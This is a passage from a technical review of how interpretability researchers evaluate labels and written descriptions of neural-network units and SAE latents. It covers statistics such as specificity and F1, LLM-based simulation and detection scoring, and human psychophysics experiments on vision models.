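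These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and *rose* with the number of active latents. But the two studies measure different things. Huang and colleagues count a latent as rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs and leave out anything rarer, which would exclude a latent active on 0.13% of inputs, the share of Arabic script in the one-layer model's training data. They also average each text's token activations into a single vector before applying the SAE, which was trained on individual tokens. Until someone runs both tests on the same latents, it is hard to say which trend would hold for the rare, specific latents that large SAEs are supposed to provide.

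### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Specificity can't detect a label that is too broad, and sensitivity can't detect one that is too narrow. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, exactly those in passages about dogs. The label "poodles" fits 500 of these tokens and no others. The label "pets" fits all 1,000, plus another 1,000 about cats and rabbits. Common statistics give these scores:

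| Statistic | "Dogs" | "Poodles" | "Pets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (precision) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes, because almost all the tokens are unrelated to pets and the unit is inactive on them. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity in the statistical sense (the true negative rate). It penalises "pets" but not "poodles", which is why the airplane unit in VGG-16 could reach 85.6% and still be a poor airplane detector. F1, IoU and correlation penalise both labels. For a rare concept, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is close to √(specificity × sensitivity), so it is high only when both are high. Bricken and colleagues measured a correlation of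 0.74 for the Arabic latent over 40 million tokens.

One way to check a statistic is to take a label that fits a unit well and see whether the score falls clearly both when the label covers half as many inputs and when it covers twice as many.

The same problem affects procedures that don't name a statistic. A judge who sees only a unit's activating examples and asks whether the label fits them measures specificity, and will accept the broad label "pets". The instructions given to Claude 3 Opus partly guarded against this, because their description of a score of 0 mentions what is typical of internet text. That might stop the model from accepting a label such as "English prose". Someone who writes new texts from a label and checks whether they activate the unit measures sensitivity, and will accept the narrow label "poodles".

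### Labels for the whole range

A unit's weak activations may fit a different label from its strong ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* extends Mu and Andreas's logical formulas, which describe only the top 0.5% of activations. It sorts each unit's non-zero activations into five bands with *k-means*, an algorithm that groups similar values, and finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU in each band. The original search method takes over an hour per unit for a single band. A shortcut that rules out most formulas without calculating their exact IoU reduces this to less than two minutes.

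The table gives averages for the last layer of ResNet-18. The paper calls specificity "activation coverage" and sensitivity "detection accuracy".

| Band | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU | Units with an unspecialised label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0% |

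Here specificity is highest at the *weakest* activations, the reverse of the pattern for the Arabic latent. This is because most units have nearly the same label in the weakest band, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and a label that covers much of every image will have high specificity wherever the unit is active. Untrained networks get such labels in all five bands, so the researchers call these labels *unspecialised* and treat them as what the algorithm produces when activations are random. A specificity of 54% for such a label is so weaker evidence than 25% for Arabic script.

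Some units become more specific in stronger bands, such as one that recognises streets in increasingly narrow contexts. Others have unrelated labels in different bands, such as windmill, closet and amusement park. The researchers judged about 85% of the 128 units they inspected to be polysemantic across the whole range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the top, but they warn that such judgements are subjective. Examining five bands also gives a unit more chances to appear polysemantic. If a unit independently had a 31% chance of appearing polysemantic in each band, 84% of units would do so at least once. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that weaker bands are more mixed than the strongest one.

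Dividing activations into bands treats everything within a band as equal. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts an activation for every image:

s(x) = w₁ P(concept 1 | x) + w₂ P(concept 2 | x) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present in image x, from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers find the weights by fitting the formula to the unit's whole range of activations on 70% of the images. They add one concept at a time, up to ten, and stop when another would improve the fit too little. They score the fitted formula on images they held back, so unlike in Mu and Andreas's method, a longer formula doesn't automatically score higher.

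The formula for one unit in ResNet-50 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. These three terms give a predicted activation of 2.60 + 1.39 = 3.99 for an image that certainly shows skis and has a 50% chance of showing a snowmobile. The unit also activates, more weakly, on dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng count this as a second role, which a list of top images would not show. Sled dogs might connect the two roles, so one could argue that the unit has a single, loose theme.

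Like Network Dissection, both methods can only use concepts on their list. Researchers can also study the activation range without labels, for instance by asking a judge, for each tenth of the range, to pick out the example that doesn't belong.

### Whether weak activations matter

Describing a unit's whole activation range takes more work than describing only its strongest activations, and human experiments suggest that people understand the whole range much less well. The extra work is worthwhile only if the network uses the weaker activations.

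Oikarinen and Weng tested this on ResNet-50 by setting one channel at a time to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its prediction error) changed on each of 50,000 images. They expressed each change as a fraction of the network's total accuracy or loss, averaged the two, and took the absolute value of the result. The table shows how much of a channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

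| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Strongest 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Strongest 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Strongest 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% of a unit's activations has about eight times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of these images that together they account for very little of the total effect. MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit, uses the top 15 images, and these account for 0.26% of the total. In the first layer, an image's effect hardly depends on how strongly it activates the unit.

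The experiment by Tigges and colleagues on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B suggests the opposite. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing this weakest 92.2% of activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

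The two results conflict less than they appear to. Oikarinen and Weng add up the size of every change, so a weak activation that helps on one image and does equal harm on another adds to the total both times. In the Qwen experiment, such changes could cancel out. The 2.9% rise in loss is also an average, so it could reflect a small rise everywhere or a doubling of the loss on about 3% of the text. The experiment also compares each neuron with others in its layer, not with its own range. A neuron whose activations are always modest could be removed even at its peak, so the 92.2% figure alone doesn't show that the lower part of every neuron's range is unimportant.

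The count of neurons needed per token by inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and covered 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is much greater. The number also rose in the other three families of conventional models:

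| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share is 12% if one also ranks the neurons of the shared expert, which processes every token. So one can discard most weak activations with modest damage, but the 7.8% from the original experiment is relatively low. All the conventional families needed a larger share in their smaller models than in their larger ones.

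Routing can also make the neurons in a mixture-of-experts model look more specific than they are. The strongest activations of expert neurons fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but inneratom-ai found that this holds only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting, just as a unit can look like a legal specialist when it is tested only on legal text. They haven't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

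## Scoring written descriptions of units

The specificity scores for the Golden Gate Bridge latent and similar latents depended on labels chosen in advance. Most units have no label until a person or a language model writes one, which then has to be evaluated. People did this work at first, and language models now do most of it.

### Human ratings

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a different activation function would make a language model's neurons easier to understand. Raters, who did not know which model a neuron came from, looked briefly at snippets of text with the neuron's activations highlighted and decided whether a single rule or category explained most of the strong ones. They judged about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in those with the new function. Because raters only had to think of a rule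 that fitted the snippets they saw, these results are evidence of little more than whether people can see a pattern in a neuron's strong activations.

Bricken and colleagues asked more of their rater a year later. The rater scored 412 bands of activation strength from 162 neurons and SAE latents, without knowing which were neurons and which were latents. Each band could earn up to 14 points:

| What the rater judged | Points |
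|---|---|
| Confidence in an interpretation | 0–3 |
| How consistently the activations fitted it | 0–5 |
| How well it fitted the tokens that the unit makes more likely | 0–3 |
| How specific the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. The gap is very large, but it comes from one person's judgement of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and annotators in the BERT study differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. Blinding may also have been imperfect, since neurons and latents can look different on the page (a neuron often fires on many more tokens). Cammarata cites the 0 as an example of how bad neurons looked in 2023, before better tools and newer models.

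Careful human scoring is also expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, a study of neuron descriptions in image models, Oikarinen (2026) budgeted about $2.20 per neuron-description pair, which paid for three raters on each of 180 inputs. The expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20% to 25%, depending on the method of combining the raters' answers. At that price, checking one description for each of the 307,200 neurons in the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

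### Simulating a unit from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 in place of the human rater and scored every neuron in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they:

1. ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and found the five with the highest activations;
2. set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10;
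3. showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with these numbers and asked for a short description;
4. gave GPT-4 only the description and some new excerpts, and asked it to predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token;
5. calculated the correlation between the predictions, s, and the real activations, a:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √( Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose the real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4, and GPT-4's predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.93, because GPT-4 picked the right two tokens and was wrong only about how strongly the unit activated on one relative to the other. If it had also predicted 10 for the first token, the correlation would fall to 0.65.

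The conversion in step 2 loses information when a neuron has one extreme value. If its highest activation is 100 and all the others are below 5, the others all become 0.

The score also depends heavily on which excerpts go into step 4. Bills and colleagues used either five random excerpts or five random excerpts plus five that strongly activated the neuron. Five excerpts contain only 320 tokens, so a neuron that fires on one token in 1,000 has a 73% chance of not firing on any of them, in which case the correlation is undefined. When a neuron does fire in random text, the activation is usually weak, and a description based on the five strongest excerpts may not cover it. Adding strongly activating excerpts makes the score more stable, but most of the variation in activation then comes from the kind of text the description was written to fit.

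A description can score well on a neuron's top-activating examples and badly on random text, and both results can be correct. The score on top-activating examples measures whether the description explains the neuron's strongest activations, while the score on random text is closer to measuring whether it explains the neuron's typical activity.

Few neurons scored well by either measure. According to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A later count put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. Cammarata, who started the project, says that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

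A low score may reflect a poor description rather than a neuron that is hard to describe. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose when it looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf raise the opposite problem, that a high score may partly reflect how good the simulating model is at matching patterns.

Bills and colleagues checked their correlations against a more expensive test. They replaced the neuron's real activation with the simulated one and measured how far the model's predictions for the next token moved from normal. They compared this distance, D, with the distance when they replaced the activation with its average:

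ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

A perfect simulation leaves the model's predictions unchanged and scores 1, and a simulation no better than the unit's average activation scores 0. If substituting the average shifts the predictions by 0.010 and substituting the simulation shifts them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. Bills and colleagues concluded that the correlation between simulated and real activations was a reasonable substitute for this score.

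### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a unit's activation on every token is slow, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two faster tests. *Detection* checks whether a description fits the general context. A judge model reads the description and several whole passages, then decides which passages activate the unit. *Fuzzing* checks whether the description fits the particular tokens. The judge sees passages that activate the unit, with some tokens marked, and decides whether the right tokens are marked.

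A typical fuzzing test uses seven passages from each tenth of the activation range, five marked correctly and two incorrectly. A judge that always answers "correct" would be right on 71% of the passages, so the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correctly marked passages and its accuracy on incorrectly marked ones. Guessing then gives 50%.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, list the costs:

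| | Simulation | Detection or fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the judge reads | 24,075 | 778 |
| Tokens the judge writes | 1,598 | 12 |
| Time for five examples | 73.9 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Using the cheaper tests with models that anyone can download reduced the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million latents from about $200,000 to about $1,300. The tests' scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the two approaches often rank units differently.

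The main weakness of detection is that the non-activating passages are usually random text. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its description is just "the word 'stop'", and the judge sees 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. The judge correctly accepts all 50 activating passages. If one random passage contains "stop", the judge wrongly accepts it, so its balanced accuracy is 99%.

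If near misses such as "the bus stop" and "stop here" replace the random passages, the judge accepts all of them too, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, even though the description and the unit haven't changed. The size of this drop varies from unit to unit, but a description that is too broad will nearly always score much higher against random text than against near misses.

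Simulation has the same bias. Random excerpts rarely contain near misses, so they rarely expose a description that covers too much.

### Testing for false positives and false negatives

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions of 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence, to see whether the neuron activated. Then they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the rest.

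On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the examples that fitted its description (its sensitivity, in the terms used for labels above), and only 50% of the examples that activated it fitted the description (its specificity). Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the description as the detector and the neuron's behaviour as the truth. The F1 score, which combines them, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so the descriptions carry information about their neurons.

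For example, one neuron supposedly responded to days of the week, but it activated on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, supposedly for four-digit years, activated on 1959 but not on 2003.

Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions can score so highly in simulation. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. The simulation reveals this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of excerpts does, the chance is

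1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score. If the examples are sampled from the description itself, half of them are "2001" and the error is immediately visible.

Among the 300 neurons, a higher simulation score didn't predict a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). However, all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in so narrow a range. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest activations, so weak activations on other things would lower the specificity without contradicting the examples it was given.

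Combining several neurons improved the F1 score, but choosing neurons with similar descriptions worked only slightly better than choosing random ones. A classifier that combined 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached 0.73, and one that combined 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron alone represented the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons worked this way. The test is strict, since a neuron could help represent a year without being the only thing that does.

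### Descriptions written by agents

Descriptions have become much better since 2023. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write the descriptions. A judge model then used these descriptions in several tests.

In detection, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, so the descriptions could still be too broad, like "the word 'stop'" in the example above. A description of a Colorado neuron could pass even if the neuron didn't fire on most mentions of Colorado, because random passages seldom mention Colorado. A harder test would use passages about Colorado on which the neuron doesn't fire, or passages about neighbouring states.

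The second result comes from a more demanding test. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of that damage they could repair by replacing the neuron's real activations with simulated ones. Simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablation raised the model's error by 0.10 and even the best simulation could undo only 0.08 of that, 73% would correspond to about 0.058. This measure resembles the ablation score of Bills and colleagues, and it tests how strongly a neuron fires on each token as well as whether it fires. But it covers only strong activations, where the neurons are easiest to describe.

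In the third test, covered under top-activating examples, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is not comparable with the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons that scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 requires fairly accurate predictions for individual tokens, while detection requires only a yes or no for each passage, so some of the GPT-2 descriptions that scored below 0.8 might pass a detection test. The model, the description writer and the treatment of negative activations also differ. The ablation result is better evidence of progress because it doesn't depend on how easy the non-activating passages are.

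### Five concepts in one description

None of these scores measures how many concepts a unit responds to. Zhang and Wang point out that a unit that responds to five unrelated concepts can score as well as one that responds to a single concept, if its description lists all five. The judge only needs to predict when the unit fires, and it can do that from a list.

The neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model can be described in nine words as "academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text". If that description is accurate, it could score well on simulation, detection and fuzzing, even though the neuron is clearly polysemantic.

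A monosemantic unit can get a low score because the writer of its description missed its concept. A high score is evidence that someone can describe the unit, but someone has to judge separately whether the description names one thing.

Zhang and Wang propose a test, DAME, that fixes some of these problems. The writer sees which tokens activate a latent, but not how strongly, and writes a description of at most 15 words. The judge then sees three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ranks them using only the description. A random guess gets the whole order right one time in six. The test covers how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it does, and the questions take the same form for every latent, however rarely it fires.

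One experiment compared DAME with other scoring methods on 80 artificial latents. Each latent had a correct description and one that swapped its strong and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents. A method that predicted activations on a scale did so for 67, and methods based on yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no methods can't easily tell the two descriptions apart because both name the same activating inputs.

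The word limit helps less with polysemanticity, since the nine-word list above fits easily. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their score doesn't count a unit's concepts either.

One study used DAME to examine more than 600 SAEs, sorting each one's latents by *dominance*, the average share of the total activation that a latent accounts for. The judge ranked 61.8% of examples correctly for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and appeared in only 65% of the SAEs, but it is unwelcome because the latents that contribute most are the ones people most need to understand.

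They also found the gap without a language model as a judge. They trained 105 SAEs on artificial data made from 128 known concepts, and measured how much better each latent matched its best concept than its second best. In 71 of the SAEs, the dominant latents were significantly less tied to a single concept. This does measure monosemanticity, but requires knowing all the concepts in advance.

Another option for real models is to write several descriptions per unit. Feldhus and Kopf describe a method called PRISM that does this and then measures how similar the descriptions are. Dissimilar descriptions suggest a polysemantic unit, though the result depends on how the method first groups the unit's activations.

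### Diagnosing failures

A description may score badly because of the unit, the description itself or the scoring. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people work out which, and applied it to all 16,384 latents of an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models independently described each latent, and each description was scored on fuzzing, detection and how similar its wording is to the activating text.

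Three experts then used the tool to sort latents into five categories. Each sorted between 85 and 106 of them by hand, and a classifier trained on these decisions sorted the rest:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy: no coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Description misses a shared word or spelling | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
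| Description misses a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two latents split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three judged 45% to 51% of latents to be well explained. They attributed 84% to 89% of the failures to noisy latents, a problem that better descriptions wouldn't fix. Their figures for the two kinds of missed pattern vary far more, by a factor of 17 in one case.

The exact counts are unreliable because the classifier produced almost all of them. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 latents that one of them had labelled with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight, the experts' manual labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The tool had selected most of the reference latents for being difficult, so the classifier may do better on ordinary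 ones.

Using scores alone was worse at finding noisy latents, identifying only 10% of them and classifying 58% as well explained. This may be partly because the cut-off was lenient, at an average score of 0.35 when guessing gives 0.5. But the experts also rarely relied on the scores. One ignored them, saying they reflected how ambiguous the examples were rather than whether the description was accurate.

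The tool also revealed a failure that scoring each latent separately could not detect. One latent activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another activated on "state". Both had accurate descriptions, but the latents divided the words in a way that makes little sense.

The descriptions influenced the experts' judgement. One expert read the models' shared description, "missing", before looking at a latent's examples, and found few that matched. The expert then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. The new verdict may have been right, but the same expert reversed two other verdicts in the same way, and the two experts who looked at the examples first made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence before the descriptions.

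They also acknowledge that "noisy" may be too broad a category. It could include a latent that responds to two clear but unrelated concepts, or one whose activating passages share only the word that comes next.

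## Psychophysics experiments on vision model units

The experts who used DECODE sometimes changed their verdicts after reading a model's description of a latent. Researchers studying image units can avoid descriptions by showing people some of a unit's images and measuring how well they predict its response to others. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how accurately people judge what they see or hear.

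### The two-image task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the task that later studies adapted. Each trial tests one unit:

1. Rank a large set of photographs by how strongly they activate the unit.
2. Show a participant nine *reference* images that activate it strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other.
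3. Between them, show two new *query* photographs, one from each end of the ranking.
4. Have the participant pick the one that activates the unit more, and rate their confidence from 1 to 3.

This is a *two-alternative forced choice*. Participants have to pick an image even if they have no idea, so guessing gives 50%. If someone knows the answer on a share k of trials and guesses on the rest, then

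accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer on 60% of trials. Nobody has to name a concept, so the score doesn't depend on a list of labels or on how well someone writes. The participants also have no stake in whether the unit is interpretable.

### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues tested whether feature visualizations help people understand a unit. They used channels throughout InceptionV1, with either photographs or visualizations as the reference images. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

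| Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment) | 91% | 72% |
| One strong (second experiment) | 73% | about 65% |

Without reference images, participants were right close to 50% of the time. Visualizations helped, but photographs, meant only as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. Accuracy with visualizations differed by ten points between the two experiments, which suggests that the exact figures from such small groups aren't very reliable.

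Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment shows only that visualizations are less useful than photographs for this purpose. Geirhos and colleagues took up the separate question of whether visualizations are accurate.

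People with experience of image networks did no better than people without it. Channels that earlier researchers had hand-picked as interpretable scored only slightly higher than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

Some channels had very diverse reference images, and the researchers were often surprised that participants still found the right answer. Participants may have succeeded because they only had to notice that a query resembled one of the nine references, without finding a theme common to all of them.

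A high score is not evidence that a unit is monosemantic, because a polysemantic unit can also score well. Suppose a unit responds equally often to ten unrelated things. The chance that none of the nine strong references shows the same thing as the strong query is 0.9⁹, or 39%. A participant who spots every match and guesses on the other trials would be right on 61% of trials plus half of the remaining 39%, or about 81% overall. For a unit with five unrelated meanings, the figure is 93%. Real participants will miss some matches, and a mixed set of references probably confuses them, so polysemantic units should score somewhat lower than these figures.

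### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A participant can also succeed by recognising the general kind of image a unit prefers, without knowing which part of it matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed this shortcut in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by using two copies of one photograph as the query images. Each copy had a different part covered by a square 90 pixels wide, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. The researchers tried every position for the square and chose the two that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

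They ran this experiment on 18 channels of InceptionV1, with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers as experts. Each worker saw one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Crowd workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the important patch | 66% to 67% |

Visualizations did no better than the alternatives in this task, although they should have helped most if they separate what activates a unit from what usually appears alongside it.

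Even the small advantage over having no references is less impressive than it looks, because simple rules that don't use references reached 63% accuracy. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave that result, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. The two experts scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention doesn't explain the low accuracy.

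The task is imperfect because a fixed square may cover only part of what matters, or several things at once. In some trials the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and participants tended to do better when the effects differed more. Still, the difference in accuracy between roughly 67% here and 92% in the earlier experiment suggests that people often recognise the images that strongly activate a unit without knowing what in them it responds to.

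### Nine networks

By 2023, image networks had become much larger than InceptionV1, and there were reasons to hope that their units would be easier to understand. A network with more units has less need to pack several features into each one. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-image task on nine networks, which differed in four ways:

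| Difference | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Design | ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50, the deeper DenseNet-201 and the transformer ViT-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on about 1 million images, against CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million |
| Robustness | ResNet-50, against a version trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input |

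The experiment tested 84 units from each network, chosen by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that large layers didn't dominate. Thirty people judged each unit for each type of reference image. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. The main analysis used the 76,000 responses that passed attention checks, such as easy questions hidden among the real ones.

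With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. Most of the differences between them were not statistically significant, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse than GoogLeNet. Visualizations were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. They helped most with GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. Units in later layers were easier to understand in the two CLIP networks, but depth made little difference in most of the others.

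The study tested enough units to detect a difference of about ten points between two networks, the size the researchers considered practically relevant, but it could have missed a smaller one. The comparison of training data also doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because CLIP networks learn to match images with captions rather than classify them. Still, the experiment should have detected an effect if scale made individual units much easier to understand.

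Within each network, people did much better on some units than on others. The cause is unclear, and how sparsely a unit activated did not predict how well people did on it. The scores for single units are also imprecise. With 30 responses, a unit whose true score is 80% has a standard error of about 7 points. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, so *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the participants with an automatic measure.

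### Less extreme test images

An accuracy of 80% is less encouraging than it sounds because the queries were very easy. The strong references came from the 180 photographs that activated a unit most, and the strong query came from the next 20. ImageNet's training set has more than a million photographs, so the strong images all came from about the top 0.02%.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme query images. They took the strong query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and kept the references the same. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and was lower still at the 95th and 85th. Accuracy with visualizations, which they tested only at the 99th percentile, fell close to 50%.

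An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do. A person who can't recognise it has learned only what the unit's most extreme examples look like, not when the unit is active. This matters because the most extreme images account for little of a unit's total effect, as Oikarinen and Weng found for ResNet-50. The easy test also didn't identify the units that people understood best, because a high score on it was a poor predictor of how far a unit's score would fall on the harder ones.

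The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones, because participants see only examples of the highest. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the activations of such a unit should form separate peaks. They plotted the distributions for 15 random units and found a single peak each time, with a smooth decline towards the highest values. They conclude that the harder queries probably belong to the same kind of behaviour as the references.

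This answer has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, not from either of the networks in the harder test. Also, a unit can respond to two different things and still have a single peak in its activation distribution. In the earlier example, activations average 2 on concept A and 5 on concept B, with a standard deviation of 1, and A accounts for 90% of them. The combined distribution has one peak, near 2, and falls smoothly from there. The references will all show B, but queries will show B about 90% of the time at the 95th percentile and only about 10% of the time at the 85th.

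Participants would do badly on such a unit, but they might do well if some of their references came from the middle of the range. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people can't understand the unit from its strongest examples than that no one could understand it. Some of the drop could also come from the images themselves, since even a person who knows exactly what a unit detects may find it harder to see when it is small or unclear in the photograph.

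### Neurons compared with other directions

These experiments all tested the network's own units. Low scores might mean that networks are hard to understand, or just that their units are the wrong things to look at. Two later studies therefore compared neurons with other directions in the same layers.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) uses *principal components*. The first is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In one layer of AlexNet, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in activations, while 2,782 neurons were needed to account for the same amount.

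Their human test covered the range of values for each component or neuron, not only the highest ones. They chose points along the range and found image patches to represent each point. Then they showed 22 participants the patches in two arrangements, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer.

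This is good evidence that people can see a gradual change along the main components, but weaker evidence that each component has a meaning. People could easily order images from dark to bright, for example, even if that direction represented nothing of interest. Directions of high variation seem especially likely to capture such broad properties. The result also comes from AlexNet, which is much older than the networks in the 2023 study.

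Colin and colleagues went back to the two-image task. They tested 80 neurons in ResNet-50, based on the units from the 2023 study, and 80 in VGG-16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and approximated the whole layer's activations a on each image as a sum of ten patterns:

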